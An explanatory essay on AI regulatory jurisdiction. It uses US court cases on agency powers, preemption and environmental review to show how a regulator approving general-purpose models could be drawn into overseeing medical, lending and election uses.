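# How reviewing general-purpose AI models can draw a regulator into medicine, finance and elections

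## Why does a general-purpose model fit no single regulator?

A general-purpose AI model, also known as a foundation model, can do many unrelated tasks, and companies build it into many products. The same model can draft a contract, fix a piece of software and answer a question about a rash. Governments oversee medicine, banking and elections through separate agencies, under separate laws, most of which are much older than AI. When a government begins to review general-purpose models themselves, it has to decide how far its review extends into those fields and who is responsible for the rest.

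Suppose a country sets up a model agency to examine powerful AI models before release. Its staff test whether a new model would help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, find nothing alarming, and allow the release. Within months, a health company has used the model to build a symptom checker, a bank has used it to build a loan adviser, and an election office has used it to build an assistant that answers voters' questions. All three go wrong in the same week. The symptom checker's advice to a man with chest pain is to lie down. The loan adviser steers applicants from poor districts towards more expensive loans than their records warrant. The voter assistant gives the wrong registration deadline, and some people miss the real one.

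Journalists soon notice that a government agency had approved the model. The agency's staff reply, truthfully, that they tested for none of these things. If testing for them wasn't the agency's job, it was somebody else's, and it isn't obvious whose.

### The model and the companies around it

The company that trains the model is its developer. The health company, the bank and the election office are deployers, meaning organizations that put the model to a particular use. The symptom checker, loan adviser and voter assistant are downstream uses, meaning uses of the model after its release.

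Real supply chains are often longer. In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) separates out the fine-tuner, who trains a finished model further on, say, legal or medical text, and the integrator, who builds the model into a product and decides what the product is for. The hospital or bank that uses the product comes after them. One firm may hold several of these roles. Where the difference does not matter, "deployer" can cover both the integrator and the hospital or bank.

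The best-known legal definition of a general-purpose model is in the European Union's 2024 AI Act. *Article 3* defines it as a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many downstream systems, however its developer puts it on the market. *Recital 97* gives legal certainty as the reason for distinguishing the model from the finished system that people use.

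A general-purpose model can do many tasks because of how it is trained. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) contrast two ways of building an AI system. Developers train a task-specific system on examples with known answers. A credit-scoring program, for instance, learns from past loans and whether each borrower repaid. A general-purpose language model instead learns to fill in words that its developers have hidden in an enormous quantity of text. To do this well, the model has to form an internal representation of how words relate, which turns out to be useful for tasks nobody trained it on. A deployer can then adapt the model with a little extra training or written instructions, whereas the builder of a task-specific system would usually have to start again.

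This also changes what a test can establish. To check a credit-scoring program, an examiner holds back some of the old loans and compares the program's predictions with what happened. A general-purpose model has no comparable set of outcomes to check against. Examiners instead test broad abilities such as reasoning, usually with written questions, and Wang and colleagues find that these scores are often only weakly linked to performance on real tasks. Deployers then adapt the model, which changes its behaviour again. The model agency in the example could therefore do its work honestly and still know almost nothing about how the model handles chest pain.

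### Where an agency's powers come from

A regulator may act only on the matters that a legislature names in a statute, and these make up its jurisdiction. It has no general power to prevent harm. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana Public Service Comm'n v. FCC* (1986), the majority wrote that an agency "may not confer power upon itself". An agency that could expand its powers past a limit in its statute would in effect be able to override Congress.

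The facts of that case fit general-purpose models oddly well. Telephone companies use the same equipment to carry calls within a state and between states. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates the interstate service, and the states set the rates for service within their borders. The FCC wanted its method of writing off the cost of the equipment to bind the states as well, and its side argued that it made no sense to write off one piece of property in two ways. The Court ruled against the FCC because Congress had denied it power over service within a state, and because accountants could divide the cost so that each regulator applied its own method to its share. The Court treated earlier cases differently because no such division was possible in them. For instance, when the FCC allowed customers to connect their own telephones, a state could not limit those telephones to interstate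 calls, because that would have undone the federal permission.

By that test, most of the trouble in the example can be divided by field, because a health agency can order the symptom checker off the market without touching the loan adviser. But if the bad answers share a cause inside the model, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to hope, the thorough repair is to retrain the model. That repair can't be divided by field, because it changes all three products.

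A broad phrase in a statute does not necessarily help an agency that wants to go further, either. In the 1970s the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, wanted the Federal Power Commission to stop the electricity and gas companies it regulated from discriminating in employment. The Commission had a duty to advance the "public interest". In *NAACP v. FPC* (1976) the U.S. Supreme Court held that this phrase took its meaning from the subject of the statutes, which was plentiful energy at just and reasonable rates, and gave the Commission no mandate to root out discrimination. The Commission could still refuse to let companies charge customers for costs that discrimination had demonstrably caused, because it was responsible for regulating rates.

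Energy set the boundary there, but a statute about AI models would set a weaker one. If the legislature tells an agency only to protect the public from unsafe models, the statute's subject is at least as broad as everything people do with models.

### Products, firms, professions

Older regulators rarely had this difficulty, because legislatures built them around things with an evident purpose. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, explain why the unit of regulation differs from field to field. American law regulates drugs product by product, because they take years to develop and a manufacturer can do little to make a batch more dangerous once it has shipped. It regulates finance largely firm by firm, because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. In medicine, the state also licenses doctors, and a licence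 covers judgements that no product approval could anticipate.

The law has usually regulated multipurpose tools according to how they are used. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare general-purpose AI to a Swiss army knife. No single agency regulates knives; airports set their own rules for them, and hospitals and the medical profession set rules for scalpels. Coglianese and Crum expect AI regulation to follow the same pattern, and conclude that no single law or regulatory body will be sufficient.

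All this depends on the maker having stated what its product is for. Lawyers call this the product's intended use, and much of its classification depends on it. Under the AI Act, for example, a system's "intended purpose" is whatever its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The health company in the example has to state a purpose in such documents, and the medical regulator can read it. The developer of the underlying model can leave the purpose unstated, because it sells the model for no particular purpose.

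In February 2024, Britain's then Conservative government acknowledged in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that general-purpose systems do not "fit neatly within the remit of any one regulator". It gave a hypothetical example in which an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a software company, which built it on a model that a foreign developer had trained on biased employment data. A rejected candidate claims discrimination. Under equality law, it is difficult to hold anyone but the accountancy firm liable, although the firm is the party least able to fix the fault.

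The law's reluctance to look further up the chain, to the developer, is partly sound. Liability usually requires that the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a developer cannot foresee most of what deployers will build. Wang and colleagues note that nobody holds telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone, though I would not push the comparison far.

A developer's choices affect every answer a general-purpose model gives, whereas a telephone maker has no influence over what callers say. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the training data and safety tuning, which the developer controls wherever the images then appear. Wang and colleagues also decline to exempt developers, who are few and keep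 control of the core of the system.

### Rules on models and rules on uses

A law can therefore apply to either the model or its use. A model-level rule applies to the model or its developer, whatever the use. One example is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it requires developers of advanced AI to publish governance frameworks and transparency reports, and sets up channels for reporting critical safety incidents. Those duties are the same whether the customer is a bank or a hospital.

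A use-level rule attaches a duty to a particular use, whatever the technology. Texas legislators considered a bill with many such rules, HB 1709, until March 2025. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk plans and impact assessments wherever a system could materially affect a person's access to services such as banking, insurance or healthcare. It would clearly have covered the loan adviser.

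Wang and colleagues argue that because the uses of a general-purpose model have so little in common, a legislator who writes rules for the model itself can base them on little except technical properties such as size or the amount of computation in training. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Such properties also go out of date quickly. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

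Rules on how AI is used tend to cover too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan read HB 1709 as defining a decision so loosely that a small business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would choose who saw the advertisement. They would rather regulate companies, and suggest as an illustration a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. That may well be a better way to identify the developers who matter, but it doesn't settle how much responsibility for medicine or banking their regulator should take on.

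A second distinction is between horizontal and sectoral regimes. A horizontal regime is one law on AI that applies across all sectors, such as South Korea's Framework Act of 2025. A sectoral regime leaves AI to the existing regulators of each field, under their own laws. For instance, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued a guidance note on AI in 2026 to the institutions it licenses. The note is formally soft law, but an institution that ignores it risks losing its licence. This distinction is independent of the one between model-level and use-level rules, since a horizontal law can contain either or both.

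Schwab and colleagues coded the AI provisions of twenty jurisdictions to measure how far sectoral regulation reaches. They left out the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. Of 97 sectoral provisions, 25 applied to AI providers, and only four provided for evaluating the general-purpose model itself. None of the four is enforceable. They conclude that a sectoral rule reaches only as far as the regime it grew out of. The study is good evidence of what the rules contain, but it does not measure how often supervisors get what they want from developers informally.

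### Two ways to fail

The model agency could take all three complaints. It approved the model, it has the technical staff, and the public already associates it with the product. But its staff, whose expertise is in models, would then have to decide how many heart attacks a symptom checker may miss, what counts as fair treatment of a borrower, and how a public body should talk to voters. The legislature may never have meant to give it authority over medicine, credit and elections, and the agencies that do know those fields would have to work around its decisions.

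It is also possible that no regulator takes these cases. The medical regulator may decide that the symptom checker only gives general information and so falls outside its remit. The banking supervisor may attribute the fault to the developer, which it does not supervise because the developer is not a bank. The election authority may have powers over parties and campaign spending but not over software. The agency that reviews AI models may have a list of dangers that does not cover advice about chest pain. Each agency could be legally correct, leaving a jurisdictional gap, which is a harm that no agency is required or willing to oversee.

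The second failure is a likely cause of the first, since unanswered complaints tend to end up with whichever body has "AI" in its name, and that body is often poorly equipped to act on them. Schwab and colleagues found 144 public bodies working on AI, of which 113 existed before they took on the subject. Only four of the 31 created for AI have enforcement powers, and one of those four has so far only been proposed in a Kenyan bill.

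As of late 2026, the European Union has an AI law that applies across sectors, with separate duties for models and for uses. The EU is still working out the details, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists draft guidelines on high-risk systems from as recently as May. Britain has no such law and relies mainly on its existing regulators. The United States has no such federal law either, and its agencies apply their older laws while states such as California add their own.

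## How does approving a model create duties over its uses?

A model agency's responsibility can widen beyond what it tested. The agency in the example tested for help with hacking and biological weapons, so its approval should have settled nothing about chest pain, loans or voter registration. But the legal test it applies may require it to look at uses, or one of its findings may trigger a duty elsewhere in the law. It may need evidence that only other fields can supply. Its approval may block lawsuits, which leaves the agency as the main protection against harm. The public may also blame it for a bad product, whatever its statute requires.

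Approval here means what *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls "approval regulation", in which a company must test its product and a regulator then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The paper's standard example is the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews new medicines and the riskiest medical devices before sale. Registration alone is not approval, and neither is a duty to report test results if the regulator has no veto, though such a duty can still cause some of the same problems.

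### A test of overall safety

In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, proposed to the US Congress an FDA-like body that would evaluate large-scale deployment of AI, "balancing risks and benefit". Suppose a legislature creates such an agency and allows it to approve a model only if the benefits outweigh the risks. Nearly all of a model's benefits come from its use, so the agency has to list the uses and estimate the benefit and harm of each. For a symptom checker, that means deciding how many missed heart attacks are tolerable. If the agency decides the harm is too great, it will refuse the model or approve it on condition that nobody uses it to check symptoms. The statute therefore requires the agency to make medical policy.

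Requiring a model to be "safe" also leads a regulator to consider its uses. Hardly any useful product is free of risk, so in practice "safe" means safe enough for what the product does. American law on medical devices makes this explicit. The FDA must find a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which it does by weighing the probable benefit to health against the probable injury. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court gave the example of a heart pump for children with failing hearts. The FDA approved it although fewer than half of the children who used it survived. That survival rate would be unacceptable for almost any other product, but these children had few alternatives.

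The FDA can make this calculation because it judges a device only under the conditions of use on its label. Even so, it spends an average of 1,200 hours on each full application. A general-purpose model has no such label. An agency reviewing one would have to make the calculation for every known use, with a common unit for comparing harms such as overpriced loans and missed heart attacks, and repeat it whenever a deployer thought of a new use.

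### One finding that sets off another duty

A duty can also arise from a different part of the law when two provisions share a definition. The best-documented example concerns carbon dioxide.

The U.S. Clean Air Act makes it unlawful to build or significantly alter a "major emitting facility" without a permit. A facility is major if it could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain types of facility. To get the permit, the owner must install the best available technology for controlling each regulated pollutant. A separate part of the Act requires an operating permit for facilities that could emit 100 tons a year. These programmes dealt with a fairly small number of large industrial sites. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases fit the Act's general definition of an air pollutant, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate them in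 car exhaust if it judged that they contributed to climate change. The EPA made that judgement in 2009 and set standards for cars soon afterwards.

On the EPA's reading, the car standards brought everything else with them. Once it regulated greenhouse gases anywhere under the Act, they became an "air pollutant" for the purposes of permits too. But buildings emit carbon dioxide in far greater quantities than they emit soot or sulphur dioxide. A threshold that had caught power plants would now catch hotels, large shops and blocks of flats. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) gives the EPA's own estimates of the result:

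| | Before counting greenhouse gases | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for construction permits, per year | about 800 | nearly 82,000 |
| Cost to government of handling them, per year | $12 million | over $1.5 billion |
| Facilities needing an operating permit | fewer than 15,000 | about 6.1 million |
| Cost to government of those permits, per year | $62 million | $21 billion |

The newly covered owners would have spent a further $147 billion on obtaining permits.

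The EPA did not want this expansion, which it had warned would "touch every household in the land" and do relatively little to reduce greenhouse gases. But it believed that the Act required the expansion, so it tried to limit the effect by raising the emissions threshold. Under its Tailoring Rule, greenhouse gas emissions alone would trigger the permit requirement only above 100,000 tons a year, up to a thousand times the figure in the statute. The EPA said that it might lower the threshold later, though not below 50,000 tons.

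The Court rejected both the EPA's reading of the Act and its change to the thresholds. Five justices held that greenhouse gases alone could not make a facility need a permit. The Act did not compel the EPA's reading, since the EPA itself had for decades given "any air pollutant" a narrower meaning in these provisions. The reading was also unreasonable, because it would have enormously expanded the agency's power without clear authority from Congress. And Congress had written the thresholds into the statute as numbers, which an agency may not rewrite because it dislikes the results.

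A different group of seven justices, listed in Willamette Law Online's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. Environmental Protection Agency et al.* (2014), let the EPA keep a more modest power. If a facility needed a construction permit anyway because of its ordinary pollutants, the EPA could require it to control its greenhouse gases too. The government told the Court that these "anyway" facilities produced about 83% of greenhouse gases from American stationary sources, while the additional facilities the EPA had tried to regulate produced about 3%.

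An AI statute could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose one section tells the agency to designate any model that gives serious help to hackers, and another, written with weapons in mind, requires a licence for "any product containing a designated model". The agency designates a model after alarming results in hacking tests. The symptom checker, the loan adviser and the voter assistant all contain that model, so they now need licences from an agency that has never looked at them. A court might exempt them by reading the words in context, as the Supreme Court did for hotels, but by then the EPA's permit rules had been in force for almost three and a half years.

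The "anyway" facilities, which already needed permits for other pollutants, offer a more hopeful comparison. A health company that already answers to a medical regulator is in much the same position. That regulator can ask about the model inside the company's product without gaining any power over models in general. But existing regulators may not cover as large a share of AI harms as the 83% of stationary-source greenhouse gas emissions that came from "anyway" facilities.

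### Evidence from other fields

An agency that doesn't want to make medical policy may still want to know whether a model gives dangerous medical advice. To find out, it needs clinicians to write test cases, agree on the right answers and decide which errors matter. For loans, it needs people who know credit law. These experts produce a benchmark and a pass mark. Developers train towards the benchmark, and deployers quote the score to customers. The medical regulator must then either adopt a standard for medical advice that it had no part in setting or contradict another arm of government. Carpenter and Ezell explain that companies follow a gatekeeper's rules on testing because they need the results to get approval.

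*The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, a 2023 paper from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accepts that there is a common core of technical knowledge about AI and some advantage in collecting it in one place. It sensibly distinguishes this from knowing how far to restrict AI in transport or policing, a skill that dozens of agencies already have and that there is little to gain from centralizing.

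Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator needs a stable product to gather evidence the way drug regulators do. Drug law defines that product by its molecule, and because thousands of patients take the same molecule, evidence from their experiences can be combined. Advocates of an "FDA for AI" tend to assume that a model agency could do the same, but it is much harder to say what counts as the same AI model. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, as does the software a deployer builds around it, and it is often unclear whether a report about one version applies to another.

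The regulator also needs to know who is responsible. Drug companies are easy to identify, and for now so are the developers of leading AI models. But deployers make many of the decisions that affect risk, and they are a separate, much larger group that often lacks the expertise, money and inside information to test a model properly. In medicine, doctors and the threat of lawsuits control what happens to a drug after approval, but AI has no equivalent of the prescribing profession.

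Drug reviewers know most of the things that can go wrong with a drug. Liver damage, for example, has its own measurements and statistical models, which let reviewers estimate its probability. For AI the probabilities are often unknown, and some of the harms may not have been imagined yet. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers only look for failures they can think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that American financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

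Finally, the regulator must be able to see what companies are doing. A drug company must register a medicine before testing it on people, and insurers seldom pay for unapproved treatments, so it is hard to develop or sell one in secret. American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners. No comparable system monitors AI developers, who could train a model quietly or abroad, although the largest training runs use so much computing power that data centre owners might notice. Even the FDA has incomplete information. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

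Writing in 2024, Carpenter and Ezell thought the greatest obstacles to approving AI models were the difficulty of enforcing testing and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They did not think these obstacles were permanent, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop. Their account also explains why a conscientious agency that approves models would be drawn into regulating how they are used. If deployers change a model and determine much of its risk, approving the developer's version does little to control that risk. The obvious next step is to approve deployers as well, and Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators may have reason to do so.

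### Approval as a defence in court

Someone injured by an approved product may sue the maker, who may reply that the government has already judged the product safe. If courts accept that defense, the regulator takes over work that lawsuits used to do. Two American cases, decided a year apart, reached opposite results.

In 1996 Charles Riegel's doctor used a balloon catheter to widen one of his coronary arteries. The FDA had approved the catheter two years earlier. Its label advised against using it in arteries as calcified as Riegel's and warned against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, over the catheter's design and labelling, among other things.

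The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Riegel* by eight votes to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* The federal statute on medical devices forbids states to impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and the Court held that a jury's verdict under state law imposes such a requirement. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the Court, added that a jury sees the patient a design has hurt but not the patients it has helped, so it is badly placed to weigh risks against benefits, as the FDA has already done. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, writing that Congress had passed the statute to protect patients after a series of device failures and had given them no federal compensation to replace their lawsuits.

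In the other case, Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a Vermont clinic with a migraine, and a physician assistant injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein. Some of the drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned of the danger to arteries but did not specifically warn against injecting the drug this way, which is riskier than using a drip. The jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic.

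In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award and refused to treat the FDA's approval as a complete defence. The statute on drugs has no clause like the one on devices. FDA rules also allowed Wyeth, the manufacturer, to strengthen the warning while it waited for the agency's consent. At least twenty similar amputations had occurred since the 1960s, and the trial court found that the FDA had given the question no more than passing attention.

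If a legislature models an AI law on *Riegel*, approval will protect the developer from legal claims, even over uses the agency never considered. The agency would then have a strong reason to consider every use, including how the model answers questions about chest pain. If the law follows *Wyeth* instead, the developer remains responsible after approval, and the agency can leave the symptom checker to the courts and the medical regulator.

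Even the device statute blocks lawsuits only where the FDA has examined safety. Most devices reach the American market by a shorter path, because they are substantially equivalent to an older product. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and fully approved only 32. In an earlier case, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed lawsuits over a device on the shorter path because the FDA had checked only its equivalence. By the same reasoning, a review that covers only cyberattacks should not block a lawsuit about chest pain. A developer would certainly argue otherwise, and might win if the clause blocking lawsuits were too broad.

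### Blame

Agencies also answer to people who haven't read the laws that define their duties. Suppose the health company accurately advertises its symptom checker as running on a government-approved model, and a man with chest pain follows its advice and dies. A parliamentary committee asks the head of the model agency why the agency approved the symptom checker. The head can truthfully reply that the agency tested the model for something else, but this sounds like an excuse. So at the next review, the agency informally asks the developer for some medical results as well. The developer supplies them because it has another model coming and wants a quick decision. Carpenter and Ezell describe the same incentive in the drug industry, where a company's profits depend on future approvals and it has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. After a few reviews, medical testing is a normal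 part of the process, although no legislature voted for it.

Companies can misread approval just as laypeople do. Wyeth argued in its defence that it could not have strengthened the warning by itself. The Supreme Court traced that argument to a mistaken belief that the FDA bears primary responsibility for drug labels, when the manufacturer bears it at all times. If a pharmaceutical company can misunderstand approval in this way, we can hardly expect a voter who has missed a registration deadline to understand it better.

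The rest of the evidence for this mechanism is mostly opinion. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), by Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, quotes two scholars who wrote in 2007 that a fearful regulator demands unnecessary tests "to provide himself with cover". That is plausible even if one rejects Marchand's view of the FDA, because the victims of a harm that an official allowed can usually complain, while the people who would have gained from a delayed product rarely know who they are.

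All this extra work may harm the task the agency exists to do. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) examined federal agencies that have to pursue several goals at once. According to Government Executive's account of the argument, *When Goals Collide* (2008), such agencies "systematically underperform" on goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with goals that are easier to measure. Agencies earn fewer rewards for achieving the hard-to-measure goals because there is little information about their success.

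An agency that cared mainly about hacking scores would probably neglect its secondary goals, such as protecting patients and voters, and the medical regulator might stand back in the belief that somebody had dealt with them. But Biber's argument depends on what an agency can measure, so a model agency could also neglect its main goals. A wrongly reassured patient files a complaint with a name and a date on it, while a biological attack that never happened leaves no record. An agency with a growing pile of complaints about symptom checkers might deal with those and let its work on weapons slip.

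### Does every licence grow?

Critics of licensing predict that these mechanisms will turn any licence for AI models into control over what people do with them. The R Street Institute argues that an agency with power over all uses of AI would be "an economy-wide regulator", taking over work that belongs to Congress and dozens of other agencies. It adds that the leading companies would help write the rules and would benefit if those rules raised their rivals' costs. Marchand expects a cautious agency to refuse any model that can give professional advice, for fear of upsetting licensing boards and industry groups. That would be an odd result, since almost every general-purpose model can give some kind of professional advice.

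Londoño (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the American review of leading models, which began in 2026 as a voluntary scheme, is "a licensing system in disguise", because the government used export controls against a company that released models the government considered dangerous. This is good evidence that a review can acquire a veto that its founding document disclaims. It is weaker evidence that a review spreads into medicine or banking, because the dispute was entirely about security.

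The history of the FDA gives the critics some support. In 1906 Congress gave the federal government power to inspect medicines and remove bad ones from sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof that a drug works in 1962. But each time Congress had to pass a law, in public and after a crisis, which is different from an agency using an ambiguous phrase to extend its own reach. Carpenter and Ezell also note that many fields have been deregulated, and they find no systematic evidence that regulation moves in only one direction.

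R Street's objection is strongest against an agency that licenses uses, and much weaker against one that may look only for a few stated dangers. Despite the criticism, Londoño ends by asking Congress for a statutory regime with "a clear set of parameters that apply only to significant risks". That is close to a hazard-limited mandate, which is a power to examine a model only for named dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

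Such a mandate largely solves the problem of the overall safety test. If the agency may refuse a model only because it gives serious help to hackers or weapon-makers, the quality of its medical advice and its value to banks are legally irrelevant. Marchand's cautious official could not lawfully refuse a model just because it can advise patients. This protection lasts only as long as the list of grounds stays closed, and a final item such as "other serious harms to the public" would undo it. Even a closed list can have side effects in other fields. Londoño reports that after the American dispute Anthropic's Claude Fable returned with new safeguards that more often handed requests to a weaker model. A hospital's security staff could lose useful help because of such safeguards, although nobody had set out to regulate hospitals.

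The agency also needs less outside evidence. It still has to hire biologists and security specialists, but it doesn't need experts on credit or election law. The difficulties that Carpenter and Ezell describe still apply to the risks on the list, since even an agency that checks only whether a model helps with biological weapons has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

Limiting a regulator's mandate to certain hazards does not by itself prevent its findings from triggering duties under other provisions. The EPA's rule for cars was modest, but it caused trouble through permit provisions elsewhere in the same Act. A narrow finding about hacking can do equal damage if another law requires a licence because of it, so the legislature has to check every provision that refers to the agency's findings, including those it passes later. If the statute has no clause overriding state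 law, *Wyeth* suggests that developers will remain open to lawsuits. If it has one, a narrow review helps injured people only if the clause is equally narrow.

An agency that reviews models only for a short list of dangers can still be blamed for other harms. The list gives it a good legal answer to the committee, but perhaps a worse political one, because the agency would in effect be admitting that the government approved a model without asking whether it could advise a man with chest pain. The pressure would ease if people knew that another body was responsible for symptom checkers, and whether one is depends on the medical regulator's powers.

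## Where have earlier regulators drawn the line?

American agencies faced versions of the model agency's problem long before anyone reviewed an AI model. An energy commission oversees prices that almost everything else in the economy can influence, and a railway board approves lines that will carry other companies' oil. Courts, legislators and the agencies themselves had to decide where each agency's responsibility ended. Some asked how closely an effect followed from the agency's own work, and others asked which hazard the agency existed to control. One other arrangement depends on how far a product has moved through its manufacture, and another on what its maker claims it will do. None of these products has as many uses as a general-purpose model, so a legislator copying one of these lines should first test it on the symptom checker, the loan adviser and the voter assistant.

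### Electricity and the word "directly"

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides oversight of electricity sales between federal and state regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which succeeded the Federal Power Commission of the NAACP case, oversees interstate wholesale sales, in which a utility buys power to resell. State commissions oversee retail sales to homes and businesses. FERC must ensure that wholesale prices, and any rule or practice "affecting" them, are just and reasonable. In *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how broadly to interpret "affecting".

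Operators of regional wholesale markets buy power by auction. They accept the cheapest offers first until they have enough, then pay every successful seller the price of the highest offer they accepted. In the Court's example, four plants offer a unit of power for $10, $20, $30 and $40. In the morning three plants are enough, and each receives $30. By the afternoon it is hot and air conditioners are running, so the operator also needs the fourth plant, which raises the price to $40 for everybody. If a large shop offers to use one unit less in return for $35, the operator can accept that offer instead of the $40 plant's, and the price falls for all buyers. The industry calls this demand response. A council of market operators estimated that in one market, cutting use by 3% at peak hours would lower prices by 6% to 12%.

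In 2011 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) required grid operators to pay as much for reduced power use as for generated power, as long as doing so lowered wholesale buyers' overall costs. Power producers objected that a shop that turns off its lights is a retail customer, and that only states may regulate retail customers. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 for FERC.

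Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion first narrowed FERC's power by reading "affecting" to cover only practices that directly affect wholesale rates. Markets in steel, fuel and labour all influence how much electricity generators can supply, and the whole economy influences demand. If any influence on price were enough, FERC "could regulate now in one industry, now in another". Demand response easily met the Court's test, because operators accept an offer only if it lowers the wholesale price.

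The majority then held that FERC may not regulate retail sales, no matter how directly doing so would affect wholesale prices. An order requiring every household to buy a fixed amount of electricity, for example, would certainly change wholesale prices, but it would be unlawful because it would set the terms of retail sales. FERC may, however, make wholesale rules that have side effects on retail markets. The majority put the demand response rule in this category because it operated only within the wholesale auctions. FERC had also let any state keep its own retail customers out of the scheme. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought FERC was still regulating retail sales.

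An AI statute could use both limits. Suppose it gives the agency that reviews models power over "any practice affecting the safety of AI models". Read literally, the phrase covers chip factories and the salaries of a developer's security staff. Adding "directly" before "affecting" would narrow it to matters such as training, safeguards and protection against theft. A separate clause could bar the agency from regulating clinical care, loan terms and the running of elections. The agency could then require a safeguard against weapons research even if it made the model less useful to hospital laboratories, but it could not tell hospitals which patients the model may advise.

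Judges would find the line harder to draw for AI than for electricity. An economist can estimate whether a practice lowers the wholesale price of electricity, but model safety has no agreed measure. Every sale of electricity is also either wholesale or retail. A developer that rents its model to the health company is making something like a wholesale sale, but it may also offer the same model to the public as a chatbot. A rule requiring the model to tell anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance would govern both the model and medical advice. Agency lawyers could describe nearly any medical rule as a rule about models, so the word "directly" would restrain them less than the list of forbidden subjects would.

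The Supreme Court had a further reason for siding with FERC. The producers conceded that the states could not regulate wholesale demand response either, so a ruling against FERC would have ended a practice that everyone agreed lowered prices. Congress passed the Federal Power Act to fill a similar gap, after the Court held in 1927 that states could not regulate wholesale sales across their borders. A judge who faces a symptom checker that no medical regulator covers may likewise read the model agency's powers generously to avoid leaving it unregulated.

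### Other people's projects

How closely an effect is tied to an agency's decision can also limit what the agency has to study. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970, an American agency must describe the significant environmental effects of a major project before approving it. The agency then decides how much weight to give those effects. Much of the litigation has been over effects that other people cause later. An agency that reviews AI models would be in roughly the same position once a health company has built something with a model the agency approved.

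*Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004; text on FindLaw) concerned whether a US agency had to count pollution from Mexican trucks when it assessed its own safety rules. The United States had stopped licensing new Mexican carriers in 1982. In 2001, after an arbitration panel found that this violated the North American Free Trade Agreement, the president made clear that he would lift the ban. Congress then barred the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration from handling Mexican applications until it had issued new safety rules. The agency's environmental assessment of those rules counted fumes from extra roadside inspections but not from the trucks' ordinary journeys. The challengers, led by the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that the trucks could not enter without the rules, so their pollution was an effect of the rules.

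All nine justices rejected the argument. The agency had to register any carrier that was willing and able to meet the safety and financial requirements. It could not refuse one for polluting, and it could not overrule the president. The Court held that the law does not treat an agency as the cause of an effect it has "no ability to prevent". The justices also reasoned that a study of the trucks' pollution would have given the agency information it had no power to use.

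The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) applied the principle to a railway. Seven Utah counties wanted to build 88 miles of track to connect the Uinta Basin's oilfields with the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new lines, studied the track's effects on wetlands, air and wildlife, and approved the line in December 2021. It noted but did not fully analyse the extra drilling in the basin and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. The Board estimated that greenhouse gases from the additional oil could reach 0.1% of the world total, about as much as Ireland emits. A federal appeals court cancelled the approval because it thought the Board should have studied the effects of the extra drilling and refining more closely. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision, though they split over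 the reason.

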